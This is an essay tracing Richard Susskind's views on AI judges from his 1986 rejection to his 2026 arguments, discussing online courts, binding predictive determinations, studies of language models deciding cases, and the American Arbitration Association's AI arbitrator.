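# Richard Susskind on AI judges and machine decision-making in courts

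## Why did Susskind reject the computer judge in 1986, and what did he later take back?

Richard Susskind is a British author and court technology adviser who has written about computers and law since the early 1980s. Most of his work on courts is about using computers to help people settle disputes, but some of it is about the more contentious idea of an AI judge, a system whose own output is the binding decision in a legal dispute. In his early writing he called this a "computer judge". He rejected the idea in 1986, withdrew much of that rejection in 2019, and argued in 2025 and 2026 that AI could resolve many disputes without imitating human judgement.

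The idea of a computer judge was already in circulation when Susskind began his work. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) proposed to test whether a society can have the rule of law rather than the rule of persons by asking whether anyone could program a computer to do a judge's job. If law alone determines the result of every case, a judge's own inclinations add nothing, and a program should do as well.

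Susskind came to the subject as a law student in Glasgow in 1981. In Legal Talk Network's *How Technology Will Change Justice* (2020), he recalled writing a dissertation on computers and the judicial process and finding only 26 publications in English on AI and law. From 1983 to 1986 he wrote a doctorate in the field at Oxford, where he also tutored in jurisprudence, the philosophy of law. In 1998 he became Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales. Magrath's *Book review* lists six Lord Chief Justices Susskind has advised, from Lord Bingham to Lord Burnett. In February 2015 an advisory group he chaired for the Civil Justice Council, a public body, proposed online courts. His books most relevant to courts are *Expert Systems in Law* (1987), *The Future of Law* (1996), *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) and *How to Think About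 AI* (2025).

### Law as hand-written rules

The 1980s were the decade of the legal expert system, a program that reaches conclusions by following hand-written rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and coded what the specialist knew as explicit rules. Susskind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law* (1990), described this as mining the jewels from experts' heads. The user answered questions about the facts of a case, and the program applied the rules to the answers until it reached a conclusion.

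A well-known project at Imperial College London did this with the British Nationality Act. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, gives a rule in the same style, under which a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act came into force, to a parent who was a British citizen at the time of the birth. Each condition is either true or false, and if all are true, citizenship follows by deduction.

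Susskind built his best-known system with the lawyer Phillip Capper, and they published it in 1988. It covered the law of latent damage, which sets how long people have to sue over harm that nobody could see at first. Under the Latent Damage Act 1986, someone suing for negligence has six years from the date of the damage, or three years from the date when they could reasonably have known of it, whichever ends later. No claim may start more than fifteen years after the negligent act. Suppose a builder lays faulty foundations in 1990, the walls crack behind the plaster in 1994, and the owner first has reason to know of it in 2001. The six-year period ends in 2000, the three-year period in 2004 and the fifteen-year limit in 2005, so the owner has until 2004 to sue.

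That arithmetic is easy. The questions that come before it are most of the work: whether the claim is in negligence at all, whether it concerns personal injury (for which other rules apply), whether the house changed hands in the meantime, and whether the builder hid the fault. Each answer opens some questions and closes others, so the possible routes form a decision tree. In the American Arbitration Association's *The Systems Will Change Before the Mindsets Do*, an interview about his 2025 book, Susskind said the tree had more than two million paths. Just twenty-one successive yes-or-no questions would produce that many (2<sup>21</sup>, or 2,097,152). Leith points out that the legislation behind the system came to six dense pages.

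So even a very large tree might cover only a very small piece of law, while a judge has to be ready for all of it. In his 1990 paper, Susskind reported growing agreement that legal philosophy raised no fundamental objection to expert systems, provided that they were narrow in scope, were used by lawyers or other legally informed people, served as "intelligent assistants" without replacing the expert, and solved problems only on the basis of legal rules, since the systems of the day could not reason from principle, policy or purpose. That last limit matters most for judging. In a hard case, competent lawyers agree on the facts but disagree about what the law requires. The rules either don't settle the question or support both sides, so the judge has to rely on arguments about principle and purpose.

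In *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, Bench-Capon (1994) shows that even routine legal work depends on the judge's decisions. He imagines a state benefit for people who are over 65, are resident in the United Kingdom and seem deserving to the judge who hears the claim. A program could apparently check the first two conditions, while only the judge can decide the third. But the first two also need the judge's assent, because "resident" is open to argument, and a judge might even strain to treat a claimant of 55 in very poor health as if he were 65. Bench-Capon therefore rewrites the rule so that each condition reads, in effect, "the judge holds that this is so". The rewritten rule lists the issues but leaves the judge to decide them. A programmer could add the useful generalisation that judges have always found widows deserving, but the next judge would be free to ignore it.

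Leith, who had criticised expert systems since the 1980s, went further and denied that law has a settled core that could be written down. In his view, the meaning of a rule shifts as lawyers argue opposing positions. He imagines two litigants in court, each with a printout declaring them the winner. His evidence comes largely from interviews with barristers, one of whom thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. But barristers mostly see contested cases, and the law would probably look more settled to someone working in a benefits office. Bench-Capon, who had worked for the government department that drafted benefits law, reports that the drafters deliberately mixed rigid conditions, which can be applied by deduction, with loose ones that require judgement.

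Susskind's position in these years was consistent, but it is easy to misread because he was among the most prominent builders of legal expert systems. Ennals, reviewing *Expert systems in law*, called his claims "always modest" and reported his conclusion that legal philosophy posed no theoretical obstacle to rule-based systems of limited scope. A computer judge was a different proposal, which the 1990 paper mentions only as something that visionaries and science fiction writers had discussed before 1970, often without much regard for technical realities or the nature of the legal process.

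### Detmold, and the article of 1986

Susskind rejected the computer judge in response to *The Unity of Law and Morality* (1984), a book of legal philosophy by the Australian scholar M. J. Detmold. The book attacks legal positivism, the theory that what the law is does not depend on whether it is morally good. As Edgeworth (1989) explains in a *Book Review*, Detmold argued that deciding a case according to law does not absolve the judge of moral responsibility for the consequences. His claim was about the act of judging, not about whether law must have some moral content. On this view, a judge who orders a family out of its home because the lease has expired is still responsible for the order, because giving it commits him to the rule as something to act on. Positivism, in Detmold's phrase, "disguises the audacity of rules", because it allows a person to judge under a rule without being committed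 to that judgement in any ultimate moral sense.

H. L. A. Hart, the leading English positivist, saw no contradiction in calling a rule both legally valid and morally forbidden. Detmold thought this confused two standpoints. An observer can report that English law requires the eviction and add that the law is wicked, but the judge who has to decide whether the family leaves cannot be so detached. Detmold made the same objection to Ronald Dworkin, who was not a positivist and held that legal principles guide judges to a right answer even in hard cases. Detmold argued that Dworkin also assumed judges could weigh principles without morally committing themselves to them.

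Edgeworth found the account of moral commitment convincing but noted that Hans Kelsen, himself a firm positivist, had already denied that a judge could apply a rule while holding it morally wrong. Detmold's argument therefore worked against only one version of positivism. Edgeworth also complained that Detmold praised the "freest" judge without explaining how to recognise one. Robinson (1986) was harsher, objecting that Detmold had failed to present his opponents' position and that his argument, though ambitious, failed from the start.

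Detmold's argument is relevant to AI and law. If he is right, a machine could issue the same order as a judge, word for word, and something essential to judging would still be missing, because nobody would have made the commitment. A better machine would not fix this. Legal positivism offers no such objection. If lawyers can identify the law without making a moral judgement, perhaps a program can apply it without making one, and a positivist who dislikes that result needs another reason to resist it.

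In "Detmold's Refutation of Positivism and the Computer Judge", published in the *Modern Law Review* in 1986, Susskind argued that computer judges were neither possible nor desirable. These are separate claims, since a critic can think machines perfectly able to decide cases and still oppose using them as judges. When he returned to the article in 2019, he singled out both technical and moral grounds. On the technical side, computers could not process speech and natural language adequately, and he did not foresee systems that would exhibit political preferences or creativity. On the moral side, he had appealed to the values of western liberal democracy. He also remembered feeling horror at the prospect of computer judges.

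These grounds all differ somewhat from Detmold's. The technical ones depend on the state of computing in the mid-1980s, and the appeal to liberal democracy depends on a society having and keeping certain political values. Detmold's claim is about what any judge does in any legal order, good or bad. The difference matters when Susskind later takes back some of what he said.

### The retraction of 2019

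Susskind took back much of his 1986 view in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice*. He reproduces the old passage, asks what "mutton-headed, technologically myopic luddite" could have written it, and admits that he did. "Today, I disagree with much that I said then," he writes, and he explains his disagreement under emotional, technical and moral headings. Legal Futures' *Susskind calls for global online court revolution*, published the day the book came out, describes the same change, from horror in the 1980s to a more nuanced view.

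Susskind no longer feels any horror at the thought that machines might roundly outperform judges. That horror may have influenced his 1986 article, but his change of feeling doesn't give anyone else a reason to welcome the machines.

On the technical side, Susskind admits two mistakes, the second much larger than the first. First, he underestimated what computers would do with language. By 2019 they could often handle speech and text satisfactorily, though he adds "in some constrained circumstances". Second, like most computer scientists, he assumed that a machine could acquire an ability only through explicit programming. This was a natural assumption for someone who built expert systems. He and Capper had supplied the rules behind every one of the two million paths in their latent damage system. By the same reasoning, a creative computer judge would need a programmer who could write down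 the rules of judicial creativity, and there was no prospect of finding one. Machine learning removed that requirement, because a system could now acquire abilities from large stores of data without anyone spelling out the steps.

This refutes his old argument that a computer judge was impossible. It does not show that one was available in 2019, and Susskind did not claim that it did. He told Legal Talk Network shortly after the book came out that decision-making by AI was "a possibility worth debating and discussing", but that he did not want to suggest it was imminent. His caution soon became outdated, and by 2025 he was telling the American Arbitration Association that in the 1980s and 1990s he and his colleagues had not conceived of anything as powerful as generative AI, and that it had arrived far faster than they had expected.

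Susskind's reason for dropping his moral objection is the weakest of the three. He says that when he invoked liberal democracy, he was reflecting the mood of the late twentieth century. He cites *Future Politics*, by his son Jamie Susskind, for the view that political ideas change as technology advances, and suggests that liberal democracy in this century may differ significantly from its earlier form. It may, but a conviction typical of its time can still be correct, and the chance that later generations will think differently does not settle what people should accept now.

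He makes a better argument elsewhere in the book. Legal Futures quotes him as saying that he can see the moral objections to computer judges, but that they can "in principle, be outweighed" by the manifest injustice of having no recourse to the state at all. In 1986 he treated the moral objection as decisive. By 2019 he still counted it, but weighed it against the needs of people for whom the practical alternative to a machine's decision is no decision. The argument is strongest for those people and considerably weaker for a litigant who already has access to a human judge.

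A good deal of the 1986 position therefore survives, or at least goes unanswered. Susskind disowned "much" of what he had written, without listing what he would keep. He moved from horror to conditional tolerance, which is well short of recommending that any court appoint a machine. None of his three headings covers Detmold's point about responsibility. Even if a system has learned from a million judgments and writes fluent English, it is just as unclear who is morally responsible for the orders it produces. Susskind could leave this question open in 2019 because his proposals for online courts did not need a computer judge. infolaw's *Online Courts and the Future of Justice*, a review of the book, notes that the book discusses AI and "robo-judges" only briefly, in its final part, and that none of this technology is important to his argument.

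## What did Online Courts propose, and how could a prediction become a judgment?

*Online Courts and the Future of Justice* proposes starting with human judges. One half of the proposal is what Susskind calls online judging, in which a judge decides a case from evidence and arguments that the parties submit online, without a hearing. The parties and the judge need not be online at the same time. One side posts a message or document, the other replies, and the judge asks about anything missing before posting a decision. When Kaplan asked for a definition in *Online courts, the future of justice and being bold in 2020*, Susskind said that "human judges, not artificial intelligence, should decide cases".

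The other half is the extended court, a public court service that also helps people understand the law, frame their case and settle. The technology can be very simple. In a February 2020 talk, published as the Henry Jackson Society's *Online Courts* (2020), Susskind said that courts in England and Wales used to send back 40% of divorce forms as incomplete. A new online form did not let people reach page two until they had filled in page one properly, and the return rate fell below 1%.

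Blechová and Loutocký (2020), who reviewed the book for a Czech law journal, describe the order in which a person would use these services. Tier 1 helps people classify their problem and learn their rights, for instance through a decision tree. In Tier 2, a case officer who is not a judge tries to help the two sides agree. If neither tier resolves the dispute, a human judge decides it online in Tier 3. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which Magrath dates to July 2016, works in a similar way, and Blechová and Loutocký report that almost 85% of its cases end before the last tier. Much of the gain in access could therefore come without replacing human judges.

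Susskind wanted to begin with low-value civil claims, because a day off work and an hour of a court's time are out of proportion to a modest debt. He thought the method could later spread to family cases, disputes with public bodies and some criminal cases. He excluded serious crime because he thought it important for a court to denounce the conduct in public. He told Kaplan that by 2030 online courts would be the main way to resolve low-value disputes.

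As Blechová and Loutocký note, the first generation of online courts has neither AI judges nor predictive systems in Tier 3. A predictive system is software that estimates from past cases how a court would decide a new one. The closest this generation comes to forecasting is that a case officer might tell the parties their prospects if the statistics overwhelmingly favour one side. Susskind left AI to a "second generation", which he told a Henry Jackson Society audience would not happen for a while. He also remarked that discussions of his book always turned to algorithms, although it was mainly about human judges deciding cases online.

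Susskind thought, when considering the second generation, that no machine would work like a judge in the foreseeable future, but that machines able to give decisions with reasons would arrive within a couple of decades. That second estimate was much too cautious. In April 2026, the law professor Eric Posner told an audience that AI already writes opinions that are hard to distinguish from a human judge's, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Susskind's most unusual suggestion was that a machine might give the parties the outcome they wanted from a court, a settled dispute, by predicting what a judge would have decided, without needing to give reasons.

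### From guidance to a binding decision

In his Sir Henry Brooke lecture, which he gave online later in 2020, Susskind described how a prediction could become a judgment. According to Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts*, AI would first give court users accurate guidance, then help predict the outcome early in a case. At some point, and more controversially, predictive systems might provide "binding determinations", decisions that the parties must obey.

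A tenant whose landlord has kept a £600 deposit without giving a reason could read guidance on the law and get a prediction that tenants with similar evidence nearly always win. She may then be quite sure of her position, but a stubborn landlord can ignore both and keep the money. Susskind said in his Henry Jackson Society talk that understanding an entitlement is a long way from enforcing it, and that people have traditionally paid lawyers to threaten or bring court action. If the prediction became a binding determination, the state could enforce it.

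In the talk, he described how this might work in Brazil, where the courts had a backlog of about 100 million cases. He was certain that human judges in physical hearings would never clear it. A court could tell the parties that it had a system trained on many past decisions, and ask whether they would accept the system's prediction as the court's binding determination if it was made with perhaps 95% confidence. He called this "a possibility worth exploring".

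The offer has two safeguards, the high threshold and the parties' consent, but whether the parties consent depends heavily on when they are asked. Before anyone has seen the prediction, both sides might agree, since both would like a quick answer and neither knows whom it will favour. Once the system has predicted that the defendant will almost certainly lose, the defendant has little reason to accept. A long court backlog makes this worse, because a person who owes money gains from every year of delay. Consent is therefore likely to be hardest to get in the courts where Susskind thought the idea would be most useful. A state could make the procedure compulsory, but the one he put to his audience was voluntary.

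Susskind expected lawyers to object that judging requires reasoning and that computers cannot reason. He thought this objection rested on the "AI fallacy", the assumption that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. His example was Lex Machina, an American system with records of about 200,000 past cases. It predicted the results of patent disputes from statistics about such things as the judge, the law firm and the parties, and people said it could do this more accurately than any patent lawyer.

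That answers the objection about reasoning but raises another problem. A client deciding whether to sue wants the forecast to account for everything that affects the result, including the other side's hiring of a firm that usually wins. If the forecast becomes the decision, the client loses partly because of the other side's choice of lawyer, which no judge could give as a reason for a ruling. A designer could remove such information, but that would probably make the forecast less accurate. Blechová and Loutocký complain that the book considers the moral limits of replacing judges with AI but not those of predictive systems, and that it barely discusses bias.

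### What an 80% chance means

The idea that law is a matter of prediction is much older than the software. It comes from legal realism, an American school of thought that looked at what courts actually do and distrusted the official account of rules and deductions. Susskind borrowed the idea's best-known statement from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". This describes legal advice well. A client who asks whether a contract is enforceable mostly wants to know what will happen if the other side refuses to pay. Susskind pointed out that lawyers talk this way all the time, as when they say that no court would accept an argument.

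Prediction is a poor description of judging. A judge who is unsure what the law requires can't find out by predicting her own ruling. Susskind's machine avoids this problem because it predicts what other people would decide, based on theearlier rulings of human judges. But it then needs human judges to go on deciding cases. If the machine took over all deposit disputes, there would be no new human decisions, and the system would be predicting what judges used to think. A binding prediction would also take away the freedom that Bench-Capon's next judge had to ignore the pattern about widows.

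An invented example shows how much changes when a prediction decides a case instead of serving as advice. A customer claims £2,000 from a builder over a badly laid patio, and a predictive system gives the claim an 80% chance of success. If the system is well calibrated, judges would uphold 800 of every 1,000 claims with this score and dismiss the other 200.

As advice, the figure supports a settlement near £1,600, which is 80% of £2,000. If each side would spend an unrecoverable £200 going to judgment, the customer is better off accepting anything above £1,400, and the builder is better off paying anything below £1,800. A settlement between those amounts would benefit both, but either can refuse it and go to a judge.

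If the court used the same figure to decide all 1,000 claims, giving each the more likely result, every claimant would win. The defendants would pay £2 million in total instead of the £1.6 million that judges would have ordered, and the extra £400,000 would come from about 200 defendants whom a judge would have found not liable. The rule would agree with the judges 80% of the time, but so would ruling for every claimant without reading the claims. Human judges also make mistakes, but not always against the same side.

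The court could try to be fairer by ordering every defendant to pay £1,600. Although the total would be right, every decision would be wrong, because 800 claimants would each get £400 too little and 200 defendants would each pay £1,600 they did not owe. A settlement at £1,600 is acceptable because the parties chose it.

Under Susskind's 95% threshold, the machine would not decide the patio claims. Among claims that just reached the threshold, the number of defendants who lost when a judge would have ruled for them would fall from 200 in 1,000 to 50. If all of Brazil's 100 million cases scored exactly 95%, the machine would still decide five million of them differently from a judge. Susskind's argument about people who would otherwise get no decision applies here too, but its strength depends on how many cases a system could predict with 95% confidence and whether its stated confidence was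 reliable.

### Were the early predictions really predictions?

The best-known evidence when Susskind was writing was a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, which reported that software could predict the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%. According to Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, the researchers used 584 cases, made up of 250 under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, 80 under Article 6 and 254 under Article 8. They took the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases, grouped those that tended to appear together into topics, and trained a program to tell from these patterns whether the court had found a violation. The program had no access to what the words meant. The court's account of the factual background was the most useful part of the text.

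That account, though, came from the finished judgment, and a court may well give more space to the facts that support its result. The study used no documents from before the judgment, such as the parties' filings or their lawyers' arguments. In 2018 Frank Pasquale and G. Cashwell objected that this was not forecasting, and Lucy, who draws on their article, agrees that a study of decisions already made is not genuinely predictive. Aletras and colleagues had themselves described the published text as a "(crude)" proxy for the applications and briefs. Their result was an early sign that the wording of a judgment carries information about its outcome, but a litigant with only letters and a grievance needs a prediction that does not depend on a judgment.

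A decade later, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI. They collected 30 recent cases about freedom of expression and tested the model on 22 of them. It agreed with the court in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the instructions. But the court had found a violation in 77%, so a program that always answered "violation" would have scored 77%. At best, the model got one more case right than that program would have. The patio example has the same problem, with builders in the place of governments.

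The researchers also had three senior law students rate the model's reasoning. Detailed instructions from a legal expert improved the ratings but not the predictions, and across all the ratings, good reasoning had practically no correlation with a correct answer. In a case about a Turkish prisoner's post, the court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical consideration the model missed.

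The study tested only one model on one article of the Convention, and about half of the cases could have been in the model's training data. It also took the facts from finished judgments, as Aletras and colleagues had, so it did not test whether a model could forecast a decision from the original file.

### Language models in the judge's seat

Other researchers have asked a language model to decide a case instead of predicting the outcome. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They created four versions by varying whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A decision-maker who follows the law should be influenced by the precedent but not by the sympathetic portrayal.

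GPT-4o followed the precedent, whereas human judges had followed their sympathies. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) introduced the experiment, in which US federal judges spent 55 minutes on a slightly modified real appeal that depended on one easily understood point of law. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) later compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy, while the students followed the law, as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to behave more like a judge, and none worked.

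The 31 judges all decided the same appeal, with about eight judges for each of its four versions. In a second experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they had to determine which state's law applied. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no effect of sympathy. Some of the judges were supposed to apply a modern standard, which looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, add that these judges tended to decide by an older rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. The University of Chicago Law School reports that when Posner and his collaborators gave AI models a choice-of-law problem of this kind, the models applied the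 governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

Posner does not take this as a victory for the machines, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. In his view, AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions and has no access to the experience and institutional pressures that also shape decisions. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the judges were right to be swayed by a war crimes defendant's character, and a litigant with a good legal argument but an unattractive personality might prefer GPT-4o.

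The result is also awkward for Susskind's proposal, because his binding determination was supposed to forecast what human judges would do. If judges respond to sympathy and a model does not, the model will sometimes mispredict their decisions because it follows the law. A court would have to choose between a system that predicts judges, including their habits, and one that applies the rules itself. Susskind's argument from Holmes supports only the system that predicts judges. The experiments gave the decision-makers tidy materials and a question of law, whereas the customer and the builder are more likely to disagree about what the builder promised and whether the patio was level. Neither experiment tested how well a model sorts out such conflicting evidence.

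The evidence is more encouraging for small claims that depend on whether somebody behaved reasonably. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 legal questions about reasonableness to 26 language models and to human participants, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the humans'. This tests the models more as jurors than as judges. The models also answered set questions, with nobody arguing for a different answer.

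In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far the quality of the advocate affects the result. They took 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four language models write arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judge in about 24,000 trials. Each advocate was randomly assigned to a side, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would have let each win half the time. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. The large proprietary models were among the less easily swayed judges, but even they sided with the strongest advocate over the weakest in roughly 66% to 79% of trials.

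A judge ought to be open to a better argument, and good barristers presumably sway human judges too. The main experiment included no human judges, so it does not show whether the models are more easily swayed than people are. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a low score is not always good, since a model that picked winners at random would look perfectly steady. Still, the finding matters for online courts, where the parties argue in writing and many have no lawyer. If the builder pays for a better AI system to write his submissions than the customer can afford, an AI judge may favour him for that reason alone. The extended court could reduce the gap by giving both sides the same drafting help, though Suttle and Lillis did not test this.

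## How did his position change in How to Think About AI and afterwards?

*How to Think About AI*, Susskind's 2025 book for general readers, has a chapter on the justice system, but its general advice about the technology is more relevant to the debate about AI judges. That same year, he used this advice to set aside the question of whether a machine could or should replace a judge, which he had been answering since 1986.

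The main idea is a contrast between process-thinking, which focuses on how people do their work, and outcome-thinking, which focuses on the result they deliver. Susskind uses the linguist Noam Chomsky as an example of the first and the diplomat Henry Kissinger as an example of the second. Polly Botsford's *Book Review* for the website Legal Cheek explains that lawyers care about their knowledge and reasoning, while their clients want to avoid a problem, settle a dispute or be certain of something. Susskind made a similar point about medicine to the American Arbitration Association, saying that people want health rather than doctors.

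A process-thinker looking at the patio dispute would ask whether a program can weigh what the customer and the builder say as a judge would. An outcome-thinker would ask whether the dispute gets settled at a reasonable cost for a £2,000 claim. The medical comparison doesn't quite fit, because a patient and a doctor want the same thing, while the customer and the builder each want the £2,000. Both might like a quick, cheap answer, but a good outcome also requires the right side to win, and somebody has to decide which side that is.

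Susskind uses the term "not-us thinking" for professionals' belief that AI will change every occupation except their own. He and his son Daniel noticed it while studying eight professions for a book published in 2015. He said judges do it too when they claim that no machine will ever replicate their insight and experience. Cross's review of the book, also titled *How to Think About AI*, suggests that knowing a little about how AI works makes the habit worse. A lawyer who has heard that generative AI is just "a glorified text-prediction engine" has a reason to stop worrying. In *Susskind cautiously optimistic on the impact of AI*, Scottish Legal News gives a courtroom example of the same thinking, "no robot could stand up and plead in court", and points out that online courts require different tasks.

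This may explain why judges object, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because one of the eight professions could be an exception even if they can't all be. Susskind wrote the book without AI, partly because using it felt like cheating, and conceded that he criticises lawyers for much the same attitude. He defended himself by arguing that readers can take or leave a book, whereas resolving disputes is so vital to society that "we should be using all possible tools". But the importance of resolving disputes could equally be a reason to adopt AI slowly.

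The book also distinguishes three ways AI changes work. Automation computerises an existing task, innovation lets people do something that nobody could do before, and elimination removes the need for the task. In the patio case, automation might be software that transcribes the hearing. Innovation might be a service that resolves the claim for a customer who could never have afforded to bring it. Elimination might be a tool that gets the two sides to agree in writing, before any work starts, how level the patio has to be. Susskind compares this last approach to a fence at the top of a cliff instead of an ambulance at the bottom. In his view, the first 65 years of legal technology were about automation. Replacing the judge with a machine and leaving the rest of the court unchanged would also be automation.

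Susskind's emphasis changed after *Online Courts*. Artificial Lawyer's *AL Book Review Richard Susskind's Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) described that book as "unbundling" the work of courts, or dividing it into parts and finding a better way to do each. In 2025 he criticised economists and management consultants for going through a profession's tasks one by one and using a machine wherever it fits.

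The chapter "Updating the Justice System" mostly repeats what Susskind had long argued about courts, though Botsford finds it more adamant. It refers readers back to the blueprint in *Online Courts*, under which real judges are a last resort. It also calls for legislatures that can make laws in weeks instead of years, and for a new form of legal personality under which AI systems could have entitlements and duties. Such duties might help a court decide who pays for a machine's mistake, but they would not supply the moral commitment that Detmold thought a judge makes in giving an order.

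### State or market

Susskind told the American Arbitration Association in June 2025 that he did not find "will AI replace judges" a very fruitful question. He preferred to ask whether governments or private companies would offer people a new way to settle disputes, using AI instead of human judgement. He accepted that machines cannot judge as humans do, but thought they could still decide disputes and win their users' confidence. He expected them to complement judges, at least in the medium term.

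He also distinguished unmet legal need from poorly met legal need. He thought an AI-based service would soon be better than nothing for people with unmet need, who have no usable legal help. People with poorly met need can get help, but it is slow, costly or out of proportion to the problem. In their case, he said, someone has to weigh the benefits of the online method against those of the human one.

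The new question doesn't replace the old one. If a state sets up an AI service whose decisions debtors must obey, it has appointed an AI judge, whatever it calls the service, and a debtor can still ask why no human decided the case. Susskind left open whether a system with no sense of justice can produce a just outcome. He suspected that today's children and grandchildren might answer that differently from their elders.

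One of his interviewers, Bridget McCormack, was already building a private-sector version. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, was then running the American Arbitration Association, the world's largest private provider of services for settling disputes outside court. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the result. The association's AI arbitrator opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes in which both sides accept a decision based on documents alone. According to the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the developers trained it on human arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases.

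The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. If the other side agrees to take part, each party uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sees this as a useful check, because parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator has not understood their case. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

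The system is not an AI judge, since the draft binds nobody until a human signs it, but it is harder to tell how much the human decides. Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", while the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a page for prospective users, promises "100% Human Judgment". The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, although a party can object to the choice. The arbitrator gets a week and a share of $2,500, which is some reason to sign the draft unchanged. The parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the main issues, so they can't know whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or just signed it.

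The system is also closer to automation than Susskind's account of outcome-thinking might suggest. Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* quotes an officer of the association saying the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment".

McCormack told Susskind that lawyers doubted anyone would want such a service, while business owners kept asking how soon it would be ready. Early demand supported the lawyers' view. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report on the scheme, the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Susskind's offer to litigants in Brazil has the same weakness. The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but few if any cases have been completed, so those figures are weak evidence. In mid-2026 it still offered the service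 only for documents-only construction disputes between two parties, though Quinn Emanuel expected it to cover other kinds of case later in the year.

The association now also sells a Resolution Simulator, which shows a party how an arbitrator might analyse a dispute before anyone files a claim. This is much like the early prediction Susskind described in his Brooke lecture. But Quinn Emanuel notes that the simulator relies on one party's submission, so a customer who leaves out the builder's best point will get an answer that is too favourable.

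Governments may limit what the market can offer. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported in February 2026 that California was closer to becoming the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no obvious errors.

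The incoming Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, promised a "cautious but positive" approach to AI, Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Public courts and the private sector may not stay separate for long, since a court can buy its AI system from a company. McCormack left the American Arbitration Association in October 2026, and Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that the AI company Clio hired the former chief justice to run its judiciary business.

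### The argument about judgement

Susskind returned to the objection from judgement in September 2026, in the thirtieth-anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*. The book reprints the 1996 text unaltered and adds a long new essay and comments on each chapter. According to beck-aktuell's German review, *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), senior officials of the Law Society of England and Wales did not want anyone to give Susskind a public platform when the original came out.

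Lawyers often ask Susskind how a machine could exercise judgement. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes his reply that judgement is a human process people use to manage uncertainty, so asking whether a machine has it is like asking whether submarines can swim. He thinks the deeper question is whether machines can handle uncertainty, and his answer is "manifestly and absolutely" yes. They draw on enormous amounts of data, while a human relies on a "modest" store of personal experience. He concludes that the objection from judgement "falls away".

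The argument works well for many ordinary disputes. If the customer says the patio was uneven from the start and the builder says it sank later, a judge has to estimate which is more likely. A machine might estimate better, and a researcher could test it on patios whose history is known. But machines' ability to do this for courts already is less "manifest" than Susskind suggests. In the test by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4's best result was barely better than that of a program that always gave the same answer.

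But besides managing uncertainty, judges decide which outcomes matter more. Suppose a mother wants to move abroad with her eight-year-old son, and the father, who sees him every weekend, asks a court to stop her. Suppose too that the court knows exactly what would follow. If they move, the boy will go to a better school and his mother will be much happier, but he will hardly know his father. If they stay, he will keep seeing his father, but his mother will be unhappy. The court has nothing left to predict, but it still has to decide which loss is worse. A submarine can cross the sea without swimming because someone has already chosen its destination, whereas in this case the judge's job is to choose which outcome to aim for.

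Susskind could reply that the uncertainty is about what a court would decide, which a machine can predict from earlier cases. It can, but it then takes its values from earlier judges, and someone still has to decide that those are the right values to keep using. He could also follow Dworkin and say that even a hard case has a right answer, so a judge choosing between values is simply uncertain what that answer is. But no later event will show whether the boy should have gone. A developer could compare the machine's answers only with people's opinions, so its advantage in data would count for much less than it does with the patio.

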